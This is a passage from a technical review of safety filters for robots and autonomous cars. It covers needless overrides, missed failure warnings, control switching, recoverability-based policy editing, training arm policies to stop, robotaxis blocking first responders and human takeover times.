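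A further test showed that the world model had not kept the movable block in its latent state, although the block was visible in the camera images. The researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same command safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The classifier on the finished world model gave the same answer for both scenes in all 600 pairs. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs the layer could tell apart to only 10%, compared with 86% for the separate network.

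Overlap is useful for comparing designs but does not predict the override rate. It depends on the size of the cells, and the separate network's overlap fell to 37% when the latent states were divided into twice as many cells. A trained classifier can also distinguish moves within a cell, which is how the first design refused only 30% of safe commands despite an overlap of 96%. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model.

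The collision rate alone would have been misleading. The two most cautious designs had the fewest collisions, partly because a ball that stops early has fewer chances to hit anything, but they reached a smaller share of their goals. To confirm that the overrides were needless, researchers also have to simulate what would have happened if each refused command had been carried out.

#### Emergency stops for harmless obstacles

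A layer can also detect a real object but misjudge whether it matters. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues studied this problem in the CARLA simulator in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). An earlier layer, Perception Simplex, uses a hand-written program to find obstacles in lidar data and stops the car if the learned driving model has missed one. It has no information about lanes, so an obstacle in the next lane can trigger an emergency stop.

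The new layer receives the lane lines from the driving model. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in the next one. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the driving model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Collisions, obstacle in next lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
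|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The earlier layer stopped in nine of ten runs for an obstacle the car could have passed. This failure shows up only in the number of completed routes, because neither layer allowed a collision. Even with so few runs, a difference this large in favor of the new layer would occur by chance only about once in 100 tries. However, each run ended when the car came to a full stop, so the test does not show whether the car could have driven on afterwards.

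When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both layers prevented the collision but neither let the car finish its route. In a separate test with a different driving program, the layer gave the planner the obstacle's position so that it could search for a route around it. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs (74%).

However, if the driving model misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane lines, the new layer may ignore an obstacle that the earlier one would have stopped for. Bansal and colleagues accept this higher risk because they argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. Their guarantee covers only missed obstacles that do not move. The tradeoff is reasonable if lane detection rarely fails, but it makes the safety layer less independent of the driving model and therefore less useful as a backup.

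A safety layer can also override the robot needlessly because of how it judges a maneuver in progress. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that check whether a fixed backup maneuver would still keep the robot safe. Suppose a car swerves around an obstacle and its backup is to brake in a straight line. The layer could refuse the swerve because braking halfway through would be unsafe, even if finishing it would be safe. One of the designs, gatekeeper, also chooses when the backup would start, which lets the nominal controller continue for longer.

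### Missed warnings

A safety layer can't prevent a danger it doesn't detect. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early monitor for lane keeping that predicts failures by detecting unfamiliar camera images. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder trains only on normal driving, so it rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones. If the difference between the original and rebuilt images stays high over several frames, the monitor raises an alarm.

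The researchers set the alarm threshold without any examples of failures. They fitted a statistical curve to the errors from normal driving and chose a threshold that only 5% or 1% of those errors should exceed.

They tested the monitor on recordings of 72 simulated drives, with the same three network designs as in the later Donkey Car tests. In most of the drives, they gradually added darkness, rain, snow or fog. A failure meant that the car left the road or hit something. A warning counted only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended at least four seconds before the failure. The best-known version of the monitor gave these results:

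| Expected false alarms | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions | Alarms followed by a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports a 1% false alarm rate with the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that setting. At the stricter setting, the monitor missed 232 of the 526 failures. It still did much better than an earlier method, DeepRoad, which predicted 21% of failures at the same setting, with slightly more false alarms in changed conditions (6.3%).

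The monitor could sometimes predict a failure six seconds ahead. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the weather in their tests worsened gradually. A sudden danger, such as a patch of ice, would give less warning.

The monitor detects unfamiliar images, not danger, so it can raise an alarm in harmless fog and miss a mistake the car makes on a familiar road. Later safety layers that rely on disagreement among prediction networks have a similar weakness, as Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone test showed.

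In layers that learn from labeled dangers, conformal calibration limits the share of all dangers that are missed, but not the share missed for each kind of danger. In the maze experiment, the layer on the finished world model missed 1.8% of all dangers but 15.3% of those caused by the block. It could predict collisions with the walls from the ball's position and speed, but it had almost no information about the block. The separate safety network missed 2.1% of all dangers and 2.9% of those caused by the block.

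An overall detection rate hides missed warnings about rare kinds of danger. A low override rate also hides missed warnings, as does a recovery rate that covers only what happens after the layer takes over. Researchers can reveal them by reporting the detection rate for each kind of danger and checking, for every collision, whether the layer gave a warning and how early.

### Abrupt and repeated switching

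Even a correct override can cause problems if control changes too suddenly or too often. Switching can leave a robot safe but stuck, as in the candy task, and Cao and colleagues found that it can also stop a policy from learning.

One experiment used a simulated cart that had to balance a pole. The safe controller always pulled the cart back to the center, while the policy had to reach a target 0, 10 or 20 cm away. With abrupt switching, the override rate fell at first, but for the 10 and 20 cm targets it stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and learning stalled. The policy kept heading for its target, and the layer kept taking over. One reason is that the layer replaces many dangerous commands with the same safe command, so the policy cannot learn which of them were worse.

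With gradual blending, the policy came to rely less and less on the safe controller. The weight of the safe command depends on the remaining safety margin m, which falls from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its edge:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The policy learns the number p during training. Halfway to the edge, where m is 0.5, the safe command has a weight of 38% if p is 1 but only 8% if p is 5. At the edge, the safe controller always has full control.

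Blending helped most in complex tasks. On a simulated drone, the blended version averaged 741 points with no violations over five training runs, while the switching version averaged 17.5 points with 50 violations. In the simpler task of regulating blood sugar, both versions avoided all violations, and switching scored slightly better. The researchers also used the blended version to train a physical cart-pole safely. The method depends on a good safe controller.

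Other work uses similar remedies. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) blends the pilot's or program's command with a backup controller's on an F-16 test jet, and gives the backup full control only at the edge of the safe region. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies a smooth layer to a robot hand. The layer trains on the same mix of original and corrected commands that it produces in use, so its training includes the situations its own corrections create.

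Rapid back-and-forth corrections, or chattering, can also damage the robot. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists worn gearboxes, overheating and harmful vibration among the risks. Smoothing the commands can reduce chattering, but it can delay or block a necessary correction. One smoothing method in that study removed all chattering but failed in every run, overshooting the safety boundary by 176 m on average. The study's own method builds the smoothing into the safety calculation. One version stayed safe in every run, while another, whose filter delayed braking slightly, stayed safe in 92% of runs.

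Zhou and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off in their cruise-control tests when they penalized large changes between consecutive commands. The weakest penalty reduced jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) by 8%, and safe episodes fell from 320 to 316 out of 360. A stronger penalty reduced jerk by 31%, but only 293 episodes were safe. They went back to the version without the penalty.

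The override rate does not show how often control switches between the safety layer and the robot's original commands. Suppose a layer makes ten decisions a second for ten seconds and overrides 50% of the commands. Control switches 99 times if the layer overrides every other command, but only twice if it takes over once for five seconds in the middle. Counting the switches and recording how long each override lasts distinguishes these cases, and measuring jerk shows how roughly the robot moved. An evaluation must still report collisions alongside these figures, because the method that overshot the boundary by 176 m had a perfect smoothness score.

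## When can the robot not recover by itself, and what should it do then?

Even a layer with perfect estimates and no needless overrides would fail from some states, because no safe command exists there. A robot's situation falls into one of these classes:

- *Feasible.* The nominal controller would stay safe from here without help, so the layer should leave it alone.
- *Recoverable.* The nominal controller would eventually cause a violation, but some other sequence of commands leads back to safety.
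- *Unrecoverable.* Every possible sequence of commands ends in a violation.

### A car that cannot stop in time

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the full width of a road, so a car cannot steer around it. The car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h). For comfort, its nominal controller never brakes harder than 4 m/s², although the brakes can manage 8 m/s². The braking distance is

d = v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. The nominal controller therefore needs 50 m to stop, and full braking needs 25 m.

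| Distance to the tree | Nominal controller | Full braking | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Stops 10 m short | Stops 35 m short | Feasible |
| 40 m | Hits the tree at 8.9 m/s | Stops 15 m short | Recoverable |
| 20 m | Hits the tree at 15.5 m/s | Hits the tree at 8.9 m/s | Unrecoverable |

At 20 m, no safety layer could prevent the crash, but the layer should still brake as hard as it can. Full braking removes 80% of the car's kinetic energy before impact and the nominal controller removes only 40%, although both crashes would count as failures in a recovery rate.

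The only way to prevent this crash is to act before the car enters the unrecoverable state. If a bend hides the tree until the last 20 m, the car must round it at less than 17.9 m/s. The boundary also depends on the weather. If rain halves the available braking, a car 40 m from the tree can no longer stop in time.

Ilie and colleagues note that nobody knows the exact boundary between the skids a car can recover from and those it cannot. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a skid was unrecoverable, since a better controller might have succeeded. On the physical car, their policy recovered in half of the runs from the hardest start, so at least some of those skids were recoverable.

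A layer must therefore rely on an estimate of the boundary, and a cautious estimate excludes some states from which the robot could recover. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, using a two-dimensional example simple enough to solve exactly. They could prove recovery in 83% of the region from which staying safe was possible.

### Recoverability policy editing

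*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) uses these classes to repair an existing driving policy. Its method corrects the policy's output only in recoverable states and leaves it unchanged in all other states.

They define recovery more narrowly than the list above does. The car has to return to a state that the original policy can handle, not just to a safe path. In a simulated highway with an on-ramp and a construction zone, some states on the ramp were safe under a different policy, but the car could not get from them back to the original policy's feasible set. A brief correction cannot help there, because the car would need a different policy for the rest of the drive.

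The method first works out the feasible set by elimination:

F₀(s) = 1 if s is safe now, otherwise 0

Fₖ₊₁(s) = 1 if s is safe now and Fₖ(s′) = 1, otherwise 0

Here s′ is the state that follows when the original policy chooses the command. After k repetitions, F is 1 only for states from which the policy stays safe for at least k more steps. The viability kernel of the small racing car described earlier comes from a similar elimination, but it keeps a state if any steering angle leads to safety, while the feasible set considers only the command the policy chooses. A car 40 m from the tree would be in the viability kernel but not in the feasible set.

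A second function measures how quickly the car can return:

- G(s) = 1 if s is in the feasible set
- G(s) = 0 if s is already unsafe
- G(s) = β · max over a of G(s′) in all other states

In the last line, s′ is the state that follows command a, and β is a number slightly below 1. If the fastest safe return takes T steps, G equals β^T. With β = 0.99, G is 0.90 for a return in 10 steps and 0.61 for one in 50. If no safe return exists, G is 0. The recoverable set therefore consists of all states that are outside the feasible set and have a positive G.

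The car then executes

command = π(s) + g(s) · δ(s)

where π is the original policy, which training does not change, and δ is a learned correction, called the residual. The gate g is either 0 or 1. It opens when the car enters the recoverable set and closes when the car is back in the feasible set. While the gate is closed, the car drives exactly as it did before the edit.

#### What the proofs cover

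Guan and Li prove that, with the exact functions F and G, their procedure finds a policy that returns from every recoverable state in the fewest possible steps. They also prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state.

Both proofs assume that the current state and the command fully determine the next state, which is not true in traffic because other drivers can act unexpectedly. The condition on disturbances also excludes the worst cases. A tree that appears 20 m ahead puts the car in an unrecoverable state, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

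The version that drives the car uses neural networks instead of the exact functions. The network for F learns from simulated drives of limited length. If the car doesn't collide or leave the drivable area during a drive, all the states in that drive count as feasible, even if the car would have crashed a second later. The networks also output values between 0 and 1, so the researchers had to choose thresholds. The gate opens when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it closes when F is above 0.9. The proofs don't cover these approximations, so only tests can show how well the trained version works.

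#### A near miss at a red light

In one test scenario from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving, a car approached a red light at 7.7 m/s while another vehicle came in from the side. Under the original policy, the car kept slowing down and collided with that vehicle 14.1 seconds into the scenario.

With the edited policy, F fell below 0.3 at 9.0 seconds and the gate opened. The residual made the car speed up in three bursts, totaling 2.1 seconds, and the car got past with a minimum clearance of 53 cm. The researchers then removed one burst at a time, and the car crashed when either the first or the second was missing. It still got past without the third, but the minimum clearance fell to 45 cm.

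Very short corrections were therefore enough in this case. But the car sped up toward a red light, which is an odd way to recover, and the training would not penalize it for running the light because only collisions and leaving the drivable area count as unsafe. The other vehicle also followed its recorded path regardless of what the car did, whereas a real driver might have braked.

#### Results on 1,708 scenarios

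The original policy was unsafe in 244 of the 1,708 test scenarios. Guan and Li compared their edited policy with one that they had retrained in the conventional way, using reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios to adjust all of the network's parameters:

| Unsafe scenarios | Original policy | Edited policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 244 that were unsafe before | 244 | 127 | 133 |
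| Among the 1,464 that were safe before | 0 | 13 | 593 |
| Total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The edited policy repaired 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, which is the 48% reduction in safety incidents that Guan and Li report. That figure leaves out the 13 scenarios that became unsafe. With those included, the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43%.

The edit did little damage, which is the stronger result. In scenarios that were already safe, the edited policy's average scores for comfort, efficiency and rule compliance changed by less than half a point out of 100. Conventional retraining repaired nearly as many scenarios as the edit did, but it made 593 safe ones unsafe, so the retrained policy failed about three times as often as the original.

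The 127 remaining failures were not necessarily unrecoverable. The gate opened in 83% of the originally unsafe scenarios, or about 202. In the other 42, the car drove exactly as before and failed, because the networks either detected no danger or rated recovery as too unlikely. In the other 85 failures, the residual acted but did not prevent the failure. Recovery may have been impossible in some of these cases, while others may have needed an earlier warning or a better correction. The published counts do not separate these causes.

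Unnecessary corrections can cause failures. The gate opened in 5.8% (about 85) of the originally safe scenarios, and all 13 new failures must be among these. Roughly 15% of the scenarios with an unnecessary correction therefore ended in a failure that the original policy would have avoided.

### Safe, able to continue, and moving again

A car that has stopped in front of a fallen tree is safe, but it can continue only once it reaches a state that its nominal controller can handle, for example by turning around. It has resumed its task when it is driving toward its destination again. A robot can get stuck between any two of these stages.

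Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes at an intersection behind two Waymo robotaxis before calling the police. A collision count would classify both cars as safe throughout. The skid tests by Ilie and colleagues also ended at the first stage, with the car at a standstill.

Berrueta and colleagues tested a recovery system in which the robot keeps moving. They drove a full-size autonomous race car in the rain at up to 20 m/s. Normally, the car followed an aggressive line around the track. A monitor forecast its path five seconds ahead and could switch to a more cautious line, for which the researchers had designed a controller with proven convergence. The forecast had to satisfy

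0.5e² + 1.5ė² ≤ 1

where e is the sideways distance from the cautious line in meters and ė is how fast that distance changes in meters per second. The car could be 1.41 m away if it was not drifting, or drift at 0.82 m/s if it was on the line.

The monitor also allowed half a second for the switch. In one case, it predicted that the car would pass the limit in 1.68 seconds and scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds later, leaving a margin of 0.93 seconds. In 30 minutes, the car made eight such switches and returned to the cautious line each time. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 68%, by the Wilson interval. The researchers did not run the car without the monitor, so it is unclear how many of the eight cases would have ended off the track.

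The car could keep driving on the cautious line, but more slowly. The proof covers only the switch to that line. The researchers have no proven condition for when the car can safely return to the aggressive line, and they name this as future work.

Guan and Li's gate requires F to be above 0.9 before it returns control, but the decision to return control can quickly become outdated. In the red-light scenario, the gate closed twice and had to reopen after 1.5 and 0.6 seconds, because the other vehicle had started to move or sped up.

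### Teaching a robot to stop

Stopping is the obvious fallback when a robot cannot continue safely, but it can be hard in the middle of a task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, studied this with vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They wanted a simulated robot arm to stop doing one forbidden task, such as placing a wine bottle on a rack, but still perform all its other tasks.

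Earlier training methods often looked successful only because researchers tested them from the start of the task. Liu and colleagues let the original policy begin the task and then handed control to the retrained one. Some retrained policies that did not turn on a stove when they ran from the start did so in nearly every run when they took over early, and in every run when they took over halfway.

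Their own method teaches the policy to stay still instead. They took recordings of the forbidden task and replaced every command with one that keeps the arm still and leaves the gripper as it is. They trained the policy on these altered recordings and on unaltered recordings of the permitted tasks, giving both sets equal weight.

| Policy that takes over | Forbidden task completed | Object dropped or knocked over |
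|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained to avoid the recorded commands | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| Trained to return to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained to hold still | 1.3% | 0% |

The second row shows why counting unfinished tasks isn't enough. That policy rarely completed the forbidden task, but it had more than twice as many accidents as the original, partly because it dropped things.

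The policy that learned to hold still kept most of its other skills. It completed 96.9% and 93.1% of permitted tasks in two groups, compared with 99.2% and 94.2% before training. When trained without the recordings of permitted tasks, it completed none of those tasks.

The zero in the last row is partly due to the choice of tasks, because Liu and colleagues included only those in which a scripted command to hold still caused no accident. The study therefore shows that a policy can learn to stop where stopping is known to be safe, but not that it can tell when stopping is the wrong response. The evidence comes from simulation, with one training run per method.

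### When stopping is dangerous

Liu and colleagues name some situations in which an arm should not freeze immediately. If it is holding an unstable object, it may have to put the object down first, and if it is pressing against something, it may have to pull back first. Similarly, a drone that switches off its motors falls, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step may tip over.

On the road, slowing down can cause the crash it is meant to prevent, as in the red-light scenario. A stopped car can also endanger people elsewhere by blocking first responders. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that the US road-safety agency had found a pattern of such cases and demanded a solution from the manufacturers. Torres (2026), in *Self-Driving Cars Keep Blocking First Responders. Feds Want Answers*, describes how this can happen when a driverless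 car cannot find a way around a parked fire truck and halts in the middle of the road. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that, after robotaxis blocked first responders, new rules in Texas require licenses and emergency response plans.

Stopping is therefore a good fallback only if the robot can wait for help to arrive without harming anyone. It can usually do this on a road shoulder, but not in a highway lane or at the entrance to a fire station.

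### How long a person needs

A person needs time to take over from a robot. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

In one cited analysis of 520 cases from the literature, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. These drivers were probably trained and already watching the road.

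The delay matters most at speed. At 20 m/s, a car needs the following distances to stop for the fallen tree, again with full braking:

| Who brakes | Delay | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer that checks ten times a second | Up to 0.1 s | 2 m | 27 m |
| Driver, average from manufacturers' reports | 1.14 s | 23 m | 48 m |
| Driver, average from the literature | 2.72 s | 54 m | 79 m |
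| Slowest driver in one experiment | 6.7 s | 134 m | 159 m |

If the tree comes into view 60 m ahead, the layer can stop the car 33 m short of it, but a driver with the average takeover time reported in the literature would start braking only about 6 m before it. Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, so a system designed for the average driver would leave many others too little time.

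After first moving the steering wheel, the driver still has to understand the situation and complete a maneuver. The studies in the review therefore recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds of warning. On average, the recommended time is six seconds longer than the measured takeover time. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Few of the dangers described so far leave that much time. The simulated Tesla with a steering error of one degree reaches the lane line in about 1.7 seconds. On the physical car used by Ilie and colleagues, the policy's successful recoveries took between 0.67 and 1.16 seconds on average, depending on the start. A typical driver would not yet have touched the controls in that time. The red-light scenario left 5.1 seconds between the first sign of danger and the collision, at the bottom of the recommended range.

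Requesting a takeover is therefore a poor response to sudden danger. It works much better once the robot has reached a state in which it can wait.

### Recover alone, or stop early and call for help?

The main argument for letting robots do more of the recovery themselves is that nobody else can act in time in a skid or a lane departure. Ilie and colleagues point out that today's electronic stability control prevents a loss of control but is not designed to recover from one, so it does little to help a driver who is already sliding. Frequent stops also inconvenience passengers and the traffic behind them, and a fleet that calls for help at every difficulty needs many people on standby.

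The argument for stopping early is that the robot's models are least reliable in the states it has to recover from. Berrueta and colleagues make this point about tires at the limit of their grip, and driving policies also have little training data for such states. A simple stop is easier to test than a learned maneuver. Guan and Li's edited policy added failures, which shows that a learned correction can turn a safe situation into a crash. People are also still needed in practice, as in the Duckietown project. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions are not an improvement if the robot did not get help it needed.

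The better choice depends largely on whether the robot can reach a place to wait. Suppose a car's recovery maneuver works in 95 of 100 dangerous situations, while a stop on the shoulder works in 99. Stopping is then safer, although it leads to 99 calls for help. If the road has no shoulder and other cars hit the stopped car in 10 of 100 cases, recovery is safer. (These numbers are invented, and no study cited here has measured both options in the same situations.)

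The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because they apply at different moments. In the first second or two of a sudden danger, only an automatic response is available, even if it is imperfect. It should aim for the nearest state in which the robot can wait, such as a cautious line around the track or a stop at the roadside. After that, there is time to ask a person, and the interruption is minor compared with a second failure. Asking matters most when the cause of the danger is still present. A car that has just recovered from a skid on ice may be able to continue, but if it resumes at the same speed, it is likely to skid again at the next bend.
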